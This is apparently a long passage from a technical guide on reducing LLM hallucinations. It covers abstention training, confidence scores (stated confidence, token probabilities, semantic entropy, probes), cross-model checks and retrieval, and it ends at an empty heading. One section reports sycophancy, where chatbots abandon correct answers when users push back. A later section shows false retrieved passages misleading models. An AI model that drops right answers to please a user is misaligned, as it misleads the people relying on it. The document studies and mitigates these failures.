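Developers can also train a model to abstain, for example by rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users may not need to look for a model trained this way. The researchers tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on three sets of factual questions. They compared models trained to abstain with a method called TruthRL against the original models with a separate confidence score. They set the score's threshold so that both approaches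 answered the same share of questions.

TruthRL had the lower error rate, but it was no better at choosing what to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a confidence score based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's error rate was lower because the training had also corrected some wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a score computed from the models' internal states. At the same share of questions answered, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's.

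The training also fixed how often a model answered. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. A user whose stakes change from question to question needs a wider range than that. If the result holds for larger models, users should choose the model that answers their questions best and use the rest of the protocol to decide when to trust it.

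### What users improvise

Without a standing instruction, a user who doubts an answer has to type a follow-up. The quickest is "are you sure?", which adds no information about the facts. Researchers have long reported that chatbots abandon some correct answers when users push back, a tendency known as sycophancy. Because most answers are right, even slight sycophancy does harm. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 questions right and abandons 5% of those answers when challenged, it loses 46 right answers. The challenges would have to correct 46 of the 80 wrong answers to make up for that.

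Precise sub-questions seem more promising because they can expose contradictions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The study's guidelines recommended asking for specific facts first, putting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, and asking for detailed reasoning.

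People spent about seven minutes per question and got 71% right, compared with 55% alone and the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's direct answer every time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options did better than the rest on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

In 72 conversations, the participant did reach the right answer by questioning the model, although its direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictory information, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer itself, perhaps because the participant had worded the question differently. This gives some support to rephrasing a question and checking whether the answer changes, though a program can do that without taking the user's time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may respond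 better to questioning. But seven minutes is enough time for four 90-second lookups, so questioning by hand would have to work much better than this to be worthwhile.

Asking for sources helps only if the user opens them. Kalai and colleagues note that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, and in the British survey only about a quarter of users clicked on a chatbot's links. Researching a model's answers online is not a complete safeguard either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who did this became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

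### When a clarifying question saves time

A question from the model to the user can help when the request is ambiguous, but not when the model lacks the fact. Models have had little reason to ask, because the usual scoring gives no credit for a request for clarification either. Let q be the probability that the model's most likely reading is wrong, m the time the user loses if it answers the wrong question, and s the time it takes to read and answer the clarifying question. Asking saves time on average if

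q × m > s

The Louvre has a branch in Abu Dhabi with its own opening hours, so "When does the Louvre close?" has two readings. Suppose a clarifying question takes 10 seconds. If the user would notice a wrong reading and lose a minute asking again, the clarifying question is worth asking only if the chance of a wrong reading is above one in six. If the user would instead waste 100 minutes on a trip, a chance above one in 600 justifies asking. Often the model can answer without asking by stating its assumption ("for the museum in Paris"), which takes a second or two to read and lets the user correct it.

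### A sample instruction

The instruction below sets t at 0.9. It combines elements from I-CALM and Chain-of-Self-Questioning with lines meant to save time or protect right answers. The combination is untested, so a designer should compare it with the plain instruction "say 'I don't know' when uncertain" on the protocol's own questions.

| Line | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Before answering a factual question, work out which facts the answer depends on and how sure you are of each. | Brings the weakest fact into the decision, as in Chain-of-Self-Questioning, but in one call instead of three. |
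| A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.9 and a wrong answer earns 0, so answer only if you are more than 90% sure. | Sets the threshold through a reward for abstaining. Change both numbers together if the stakes are higher or lower. |
| Do not present a guess as a fact. | Takes the place of I-CALM's principles, without which GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers. |
| Give the answer first, in at most three sentences, and then your confidence as a percentage. | Saves reading time, which can pay for lookups. The request for confidence also guards against needless abstention. |
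| If you don't know, say so in one sentence and name the best place to look. | Shortens the lookup that follows an abstention. |
| If my question has more than one likely meaning, state the one you assumed. Ask me only if a wrong assumption would be costly. | Keeps clarifying questions for cases where they save time. |
| If I question your answer, change it only if you can name a specific error or new evidence. | Makes it less likely that "are you sure?" will turn a right answer into a wrong one. |

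## Measuring how uncertain one model is about its answer

With the sample instruction, the model gives its confidence as a percentage, which a program can use as an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation. A program can also score an answer from the probabilities the model computes while writing, from how much the answer changes when the question is repeated or reworded, or from the model's internal state before it writes anything. These scores differ in how many model calls and how much access to the model they require. All of them can miss errors, because a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time with high confidence.

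### Stated confidence

The model can state its confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a second call. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used a second call that showed the model the question and its answer and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The uncertainty score is 100 minus that number. The reply is only a few tokens long, so the user hardly waits. The method works with any chatbot.

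*EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about land change in four decades of satellite imagery. Each agent gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Answers in the high-confidence band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% |
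| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89% |

With 30% of answers flagged, an AUROC of 0.79 is about enough for the 3.3-fold cut in the earlier example, but a tenfold cut needs 0.92.

A confidence threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another, because the models use the scale very differently. On average, Gemini 3 Flash was more confident in its wrong answers than Opus 5.5 was in its right ones. Low confidence was also a weak sign of error. In the low-confidence band, 79% of Opus 5.5's answers and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's were still right, so about four in five flags on these answers would be false alarms.

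How well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.65 overall but ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 across subject areas. On factual questions it reached 0.78, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.77.

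A more capable model doesn't necessarily give a better uncertainty signal. In a pilot with 108 medical trials per model, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. With so few trials, some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it had no AUROC.

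Some small models use only a few confidence values. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models score educational assessments and state their confidence. Claude Haiku used 13 different values and reached an AUROC of 0.86. Gemini Lite used three, mostly near 1, and reached 0.68. When most answers share one value, a threshold can only flag all of those answers or none of them. Other models' confidence values barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for Gemma 3 1B.

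A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the confidence. This can work much worse than asking the model for a number. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.81 with stated confidence and 0.51 with P(True). It was the only one of five models whose stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. The other four gave average confidences of 95% to 99%.

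### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is useless for flagging because any threshold flags either every answer or none.

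A model's probabilities can also separate right answers from wrong ones well even when they are poorly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for Microsoft-Decision-1, although its probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 33 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low. A threshold of 0.90 would have held back 37 of its answers in Spanish, only three of them wrong, and 45 in English, only four of them wrong.

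A designer can repair calibration afterwards. If a test on questions with known answers shows that answers scored "90%" are right only 70% of the time, the program can relabel that score as 70%. Relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged and can't repair poor discrimination. It therefore makes sense to compare scores on discrimination first, even though Chow's rule also needs a calibrated probability.

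Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that when a model's uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, lowering its error rate means discarding many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible (under 5%) only at 0.95 or above. They recommend plotting the share of right answers lost at each error rate, because the AUROC can hide a large loss at the error rate a designer wants.

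### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. This needs no extra call to the model, but the provider has to return the probabilities, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Volume* that most closed models don't make them available.

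Multiplying the token probabilities together penalizes long answers. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, while twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, even though each token in the longer answer is more probable. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the probabilities. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example where the average is −0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 per token.

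Averaging doesn't solve a second problem. Several wordings can express the same answer. "Tuesday" and "It closes on Tuesdays" split the probability between them, so a model that is sure of the fact may look unsure. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that token probabilities mix variation in wording with variation in meaning.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each option has one label. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to the option they select. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, with GPT-6 Luna Decisions at 0.895 and JEV 1.13 at 0.901. JEV gave 877 of its 1,273 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 15 of those were wrong. Withholding the other 31% of its answers would have left wrong answers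 on 1.2% of all questions. Solar Decide gave 1,017 answers a probability that high, and 110 of those were wrong, so the same threshold would have left wrong answers on 8.6% of all questions.

For short free-text answers, a program can estimate the model's confidence from the first token alone. *The First Token Knows* computes a confidence score from the 100 most likely candidates for the first token of a single answer. Its prompt tells the model to answer in as few words as possible and without explanation. Without this instruction, a reply might begin "The museum closes on", and the score would then measure the model's confidence in the word "The" rather than in the day.

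The probability of one answer doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy does. It is the sum of −p ln p over all possible answers, where p is the probability of each, and it is low when one answer dominates. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) No program can list every possible answer, so Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, estimate the entropy from the most likely ones. Their method, PRO, samples ten answers and drops those with a probability below a cut-off, which they tuned on about 100 questions. If the K answers that remain have probabilities p₁ to p_K, in falling order, the score can be written as

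PRO = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − Σ pᵢ) ln p_K

The first part of the score is the kept answers' contribution to the entropy. The second part treats the leftover probability as if it were split among other answers, each as likely as the least likely answer kept. If the sampling found the most likely answers, none of the others can be more likely than that, so the true entropy is at least as high as the score. For kept answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first part is 0.86 and the second is 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, so the score is 1.09 nats.

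Across five open models and three sets of questions, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the single most likely answer, which takes much less computation to obtain. A designer who already has token probabilities may therefore gain little from the extra samples. The models were old, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families, so the gap could be different today.

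### Agreement among repeated answers

If a provider doesn't return probabilities, a program can send the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. The sampling has to allow some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. For numbers or multiple-choice options, the uncertainty score can be the share of answers that differ from the most common one. The calls add little waiting time if they run in parallel, but the operator pays for all of them.

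For free text, the program first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a method for this in 2023, called semantic entropy. A separate model checks each pair of answers, and the program groups two answers together if each implies the other. The program then computes the entropy of the groups. In the version that works without token probabilities, the probability p of each group is its share of the samples.

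Suppose that a program asks ten times which day the Louvre closes, and the model says Monday seven times, Tuesday twice and Wednesday once. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same majority as the first example but a higher entropy, 0.94, because the other three answers all differ. Here the majority answer is wrong, and a protocol with an entropy threshold below 0.80 would flag it.

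Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that outputs "Monday" 90% of the time will output it in all ten samples in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), making the score 0. With twenty samples, this happens in about 12% of cases.

Published results for semantic entropy vary widely. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 0.62, but they generated the samples with a technique designed to make them differ, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.70 on one dataset, hardly better than the 0.68 for the probability of the whole answer, and 0.46 on another where almost every answer was wrong. So the ten calls for semantic entropy don't reliably give a better score than one call with token probabilities.

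Disagreement among samples can also come from an ambiguous question, such as one that could refer to the Louvre in Paris or in Abu Dhabi. Li and colleagues call this external uncertainty. They detect it by having a model write roughly 20 versions of the question and measuring how much they differ in meaning. If they differ widely, the remedy is to ask a clarifying question.

Long replies need different treatment because two of them almost always differ somewhere. A program can split each reply into single claims and score them separately, but this multiplies the work, and the results don't look better than for short answers. Yona and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies.

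### Varying the question

A model may get a fact right under one wording and wrong under another. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The researchers collected questions that three small models had answered correctly six times out of six. When they changed the text around the questions, the models got 3% to 14% of them wrong.

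Repeating a question in the same words can't reveal an error if the model always gives the same answer to that wording. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) describes DiverseAgentEntropy, a method that varies the question instead. The model writes several questions that all depend on the same fact. For the Louvre's weekly closing day, they might include "On which day should a visitor avoid the Louvre?" and "How does the Louvre's weekly closing day affect tour operators?" Five copies of the model each answer a different question, and the program extracts what each reply implies about the answer to the original question.

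In each round, the program then pairs copies that disagree. Each copy receives the other's question and answer, and either keeps or changes its own answer. This continues until all the copies agree, all keep their answers for two rounds, or they reach a limit. The program then computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to copies that changed their answers often. After R rounds, a copy that changed its answer r times has a weight proportional to R − r + 1.

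Suppose that after three rounds, three copies have said Tuesday every time and two have changed their answer once, ending on Monday. Their weights are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, so Tuesday gets 12/18 of the total and Monday gets 6/18, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. The stricter of the protocol's two versions withholds its answer when the entropy is above 0.67 nats, the entropy of a three-to-two split, so it would release "Tuesday".

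Feng and colleagues tested the method on five question sets with two models that are now old. They compared it with semantic entropy from five samples.

| Model and method | AUROC | Right | Wrong | Withheld or declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one answer | – | 71% | 17% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, DiverseAgentEntropy | 0.83 (semantic entropy 0.79) | 69% | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B, one answer | – | 77% | 22% | 1% |
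| Llama 3 70B, DiverseAgentEntropy | 0.71 (semantic entropy 0.69) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

(Right, wrong and withheld are shares of all questions, rounded.)

DiverseAgentEntropy cut wrong answers by a factor of 1.8 for Claude and 1.5 for Llama. It lost almost no right answers, because the exchange between copies of the model also corrected some errors. A majority vote among five ordinary samples lowered Claude's wrong answers only from 16.8% to 15.4%. But DiverseAgentEntropy takes about 25 calls per question, compared with six for semantic entropy. Many of its calls must run one after another, so the user also waits longer.

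Rewording can't help if every wording leads to the same error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one tested rewording corrects from those that none does, and notes that this division depends on which rewordings are tested. Feng and colleagues also ran their method on 50 questions that the models couldn't answer. The copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and never agreed in 36%, but in 10% they all agreed on a wrong answer.

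### Scores computed before the answer

Getting a confidence score before the model starts writing can save users a long wait for an answer the protocol would withhold. The simplest way to get this score is to ask the model for it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to solve the problem, to think briefly about its difficulty and what might go wrong, and to output only a confidence score. This method adds one short call and works with any chatbot.

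With an open model, a program can read the internal state directly. As the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The program saves these numbers just before the model writes its first token. A probe, a simple formula fitted to questions with known results, then uses them to predict whether the answer will be right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, each hidden state had 2,048 numbers, and the probes were fitted to 784 questions. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used the same idea to predict accuracy from the question alone, and its probes also work for free-text answers.

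*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compared scores computed before and after Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered a question. The early score took 25 to 44 milliseconds. The later one took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to write out its reasoning and answer first, but it had a higher AUROC and better calibration. The early score can't reflect mistakes in the reasoning and is the same for every answer to a given question, so it is more useful for deciding whether to attempt a question, search for the answer or use a stronger model than for deciding whether to release a finished answer.

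### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Scores that rely on variation between samples can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. Such an error has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a right answer the model always gives. If 20 of 80 wrong answers are self-consistent, the score can catch at most the other 60, and withholding those cuts the effective risk by a factor of four at best. To catch any of the 20, the protocol would have to flag every unanimous answer, including most of the right ones.

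Simhi and colleagues measured how often models were confident when they made errors on questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. They used three measures of certainty: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the threshold in 9% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

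If these shares held for all errors, such a threshold would flag at most 91% of errors in the best case and 57% in the worst. Withholding every flagged answer would then cut the number of wrong answers accepted by a factor of at most about 11 in the best case and 2.3 in the worst, so a tenfold cut would be possible only near the favourable end of the range. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also flag more right answers.

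But the shares probably don't carry over exactly. About 3% of all questions were ones that Llama 3.1 8B could answer but got wrong. It failed every attempt on another 31% of the questions in one dataset and 64% in the other, and the study didn't measure its confidence in those errors. The model might be less confident in them because it lacks the fact, or more confident if it learned a false one. The overall ceiling on recall could therefore be higher or lower than the HACK figures suggest.

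The study also used small open models from 2024, so it provides only limited evidence about larger ones. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. Training models to follow instructions seemed to make them more confident in their errors. The most confident 20% or so of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5 before this training and at least 0.9 after it.

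More samples won't help with confident errors. Rewording the prompt may help less than usual, since these errors recurred on the same questions under different prompts more often than other errors did. Probes did better than certainty scores, especially when Simhi and colleagues trained them on extra examples of confident errors, but they still missed many. Comparing the answer with answers from other companies' models can catch some of the rest, according to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*.

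### Wording that matches internal uncertainty

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. They note that AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, that probes trained to detect truth often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models trained to report their own deliberate violations of safety rules did not learn to report hallucinations. They also cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, though these proofs give little indication of how close to perfect a model could get.

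The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show where the limit is. The AUROCs that Yona and colleagues cite come mainly from GPT-4 and models of its generation, and the higher results from 2026 are for multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score. Yona and colleagues say that 0.95 is far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge, yet Feng and colleagues reported 0.947 with Claude 3 Sonnet on 459 questions about obscure subjects. That was the best of ten results, and the same method reached only 0.62 on common misconceptions. Researchers who expect better probes to find a hidden representation of truth can cite the probes in HACK, but Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact.

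One proposal is to aim for faithful uncertainty, where the wording of an answer matches the model's internal uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and "I am not sure" that it might well give a different one. A model can in principle do this without knowing whether it is right. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining would discard about 60 right answers to avoid about 40 wrong ones, while a faithful model would give all 100 with a suitable hedge.

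*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Each sentence gets a rating from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounds and another for the model's internal confidence. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the two ratings. For example, if seven out of ten sampled answers give Monday as the day the Louvre closes, internal confidence is 0.7. "The Louvre closes on Monday" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.7. "It probably closes on Monday" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which would make it perfectly faithful even though the answer is wrong, since the Louvre closes on Tuesday.

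Faithful wording could therefore replace a separate uncertainty score, but it also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If all ten samples give the wrong answer "Monday", the faithful answer is a plain "Monday". Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and say that only better knowledge can reduce them. Hedging also doesn't lower effective risk by itself, because a user who accepts "probably Monday" has still accepted a wrong answer. A model may also learn to imitate the style, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without its wording reflecting any internal state.

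### Choosing a score

Stated confidence is a sensible starting point because it works with every model and adds almost no waiting. If token probabilities are available, they are worth testing alongside it. Repeated sampling takes several times as much compute, so it is worth using only if it does clearly better on the protocol's own questions. The AUROCs below come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

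| Score | Access needed | Extra calls | Reported AUROC | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Any chatbot | 0 or 1 | 0.67–0.84 for 2026 models in EarthRecord | Any task, if the model uses a range of values |
| Probability of the chosen option | Option probabilities | 0 | 0.78–0.90 for 2026 decision models | Multiple choice and classification |
| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | 0 | 0.72 on average for older open models | Short factual answers |
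| PRO | Token probabilities | About 10, in parallel | 0.74 on average for the same models | Short answers with several plausible alternatives |
| Semantic entropy | Any chatbot, plus a model to compare meanings | 5–10, in parallel | 0.62–0.79 on average for older models | Short factual answers in varied wording |
| DiverseAgentEntropy | Any chatbot | About 25, partly in sequence | 0.71–0.83 for 2024 models | Costly mistakes, when the user can wait |
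| Probe on the question | Hidden states and questions with known results | 0 | Lower than after the answer on Qwen3-8B | Deciding whether to attempt, search or hand over |

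## Checking and repairing doubtful answers before the user sees them

The protocol can send a flagged answer to a second stage before the user sees it. There, a program asks a different model, looks the claim up in documents, tries to correct the answer, or makes it less specific. The user then checks only what this stage leaves unsettled. Answers with a low uncertainty score skip this stage, so any errors among them still reach the user.

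### Asking a second model

Asking a model the same question again won't reveal an error it makes every time, but asking a different model may. The more often the two models are wrong on the same questions, the fewer errors this check catches. Suppose each model gets 80 of the 1,000 questions in the running example wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the questions, or about 6. If the second model also gets half of the first model's 80 wrong, both are wrong on 4%, or 40.

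Measured overlaps are much closer to 4% than to 0.64%. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested four models from different companies on maths, science and general knowledge. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.47, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. It was 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family and 0.68 for repeated answers from a single model. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

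e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 0.08, this gives an overlap of 4.1% for models from different companies and 5.6% for one model asked twice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on only 41 questions and found a correlation of 0.43 with one way of grading and 0.21 with another. Those correlations would give overlaps of 3.8% and 2.2%.

A program that compares two models' answers can detect an error even when both models are wrong, as long as their answers differ. An error gets through only if both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time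 on the other, compared with 13% by chance.

If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the example's 40 shared errors, 24 errors would pass as agreement. The comparison would catch the other 56 of the 80 wrong answers, an error recall of 0.7. It would also raise 40 false alarms on questions where only the second model is wrong, for a total of 96 flagged answers. A single-model score would need an AUROC of about 0.94 to do as well, and few of the measured scores come close.

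Recall can be much lower in some subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, 35 errors in the example would get through, and recall would fall to 0.56. The 87% may be somewhat too high, because a few of the hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on contested doctrine, and the models may have agreed on a defensible answer. Errors may coincide less often on free-text questions, which allow more ways to be wrong. But two models that both reason from the Musée d'Orsay's closing day will both wrongly say that the Louvre closes on Monday.

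Comparing models is often more useful for finding doubtful answers than for choosing the right one. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. If one model is clearly the best, a protocol should use that model's answer and consult another only to decide whether to doubt that answer.

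Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another, as they tend to in maths. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, Liu's four models answered 70% correctly by voting, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 samples from one model. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, and they did so on only 0.4% of problems in MATH-500, another maths set. The rate was 3.0% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. A unanimous answer was therefore right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The panel's overall accuracy was 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, which is low for such models, so unanimous answers are probably more reliable in ordinary use.

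Adding more models soon stops helping when their errors are strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. If ρ is that correlation, the average of n estimates is worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. This is about 1.65 for 30 estimates and can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

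Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors either. On one leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. They also found that the errors of more accurate models coincide more, so the problem may grow as models improve.

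Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which pairs of models fail together. They compressed ordinary writing from 38 models, two models at a time, because texts that share patterns compress better together. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large among the least similar pairs by this measure as among the most similar (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). The measure might help a designer shortlist pairs without an answer key, but Tieman and Markou didn't test whether such pairs make a better panel. Running the candidates on questions with known answers and counting the wrong answers they share is safer.

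Long answers, such as reports or code, are hard to compare, so the second model has to review the text instead. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. This suggests that a different model adds more new findings than a second review by the same model, though the overlap would also be lower if one model found fewer problems.

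All this takes little programming. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which Manrique and colleagues used for all 15 models, let one program send questions to many companies' models.

### Looking the claim up in documents

Checking an answer against documents can catch errors that every model shares. The program first splits the answer into single claims and searches for passages about each one. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme searched a copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. A language model then judges whether the passages support the claim. It helps to distinguish passages that contradict the claim from those that don't settle it, because failing to find support is weak evidence of an error.

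A passage can match the words of a claim without being about the same thing. A search for evidence that "the Louvre closes on Monday" might return a page about the Musée d'Orsay that includes the words "the museum closes on Mondays". A judge that compares only the wording would count this as support. Each claim should name its subject instead of using "it", and the judge should confirm that the passage is about that subject and is still current.

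Commercial tools for US lawyers that retrieve documents before answering still gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time in research that Manrique and colleagues cite. Sources that a model names from memory can't replace retrieval. In the Colombian test, only about half of the laws and articles that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. A program can at least catch the nonexistent ones by looking them up.

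A false or outdated passage in the prompt can do more harm than no passage. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without a passage, it answered Joe Biden, which was correct at the time of its training, and the first token of its answer had a logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of 30.6. When the prompt included a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered with that name, and the first token's logit rose to 45.3.

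For the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that they contained plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered the questions 15 times each with no passage, with the true passage and with the false one. True passages generally made the answers more accurate and less uncertain. With false passages, the models answered many questions wrong on nearly every attempt. These included questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and even on those their uncertainty stayed low.

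An uncertainty score computed after retrieval can miss an error that the retrieval introduced. As a safeguard, the program can keep the answer the model gave before it saw any documents. If the answer after retrieval is different, the program can look for an independent source or leave the question to the user. The difference doesn't show which answer is wrong, since the document may be newer than the model's training data. Zhou and colleagues detected unreliable answers better with probes on the models' hidden states, but that requires an open model. Larger models may be harder to mislead.

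Including the first model's answer in a second model's prompt carries the same risk, because a confident wrong answer is also misleading context. The program should send the second model only the original question and then compare the two answers.

### Correcting the answer

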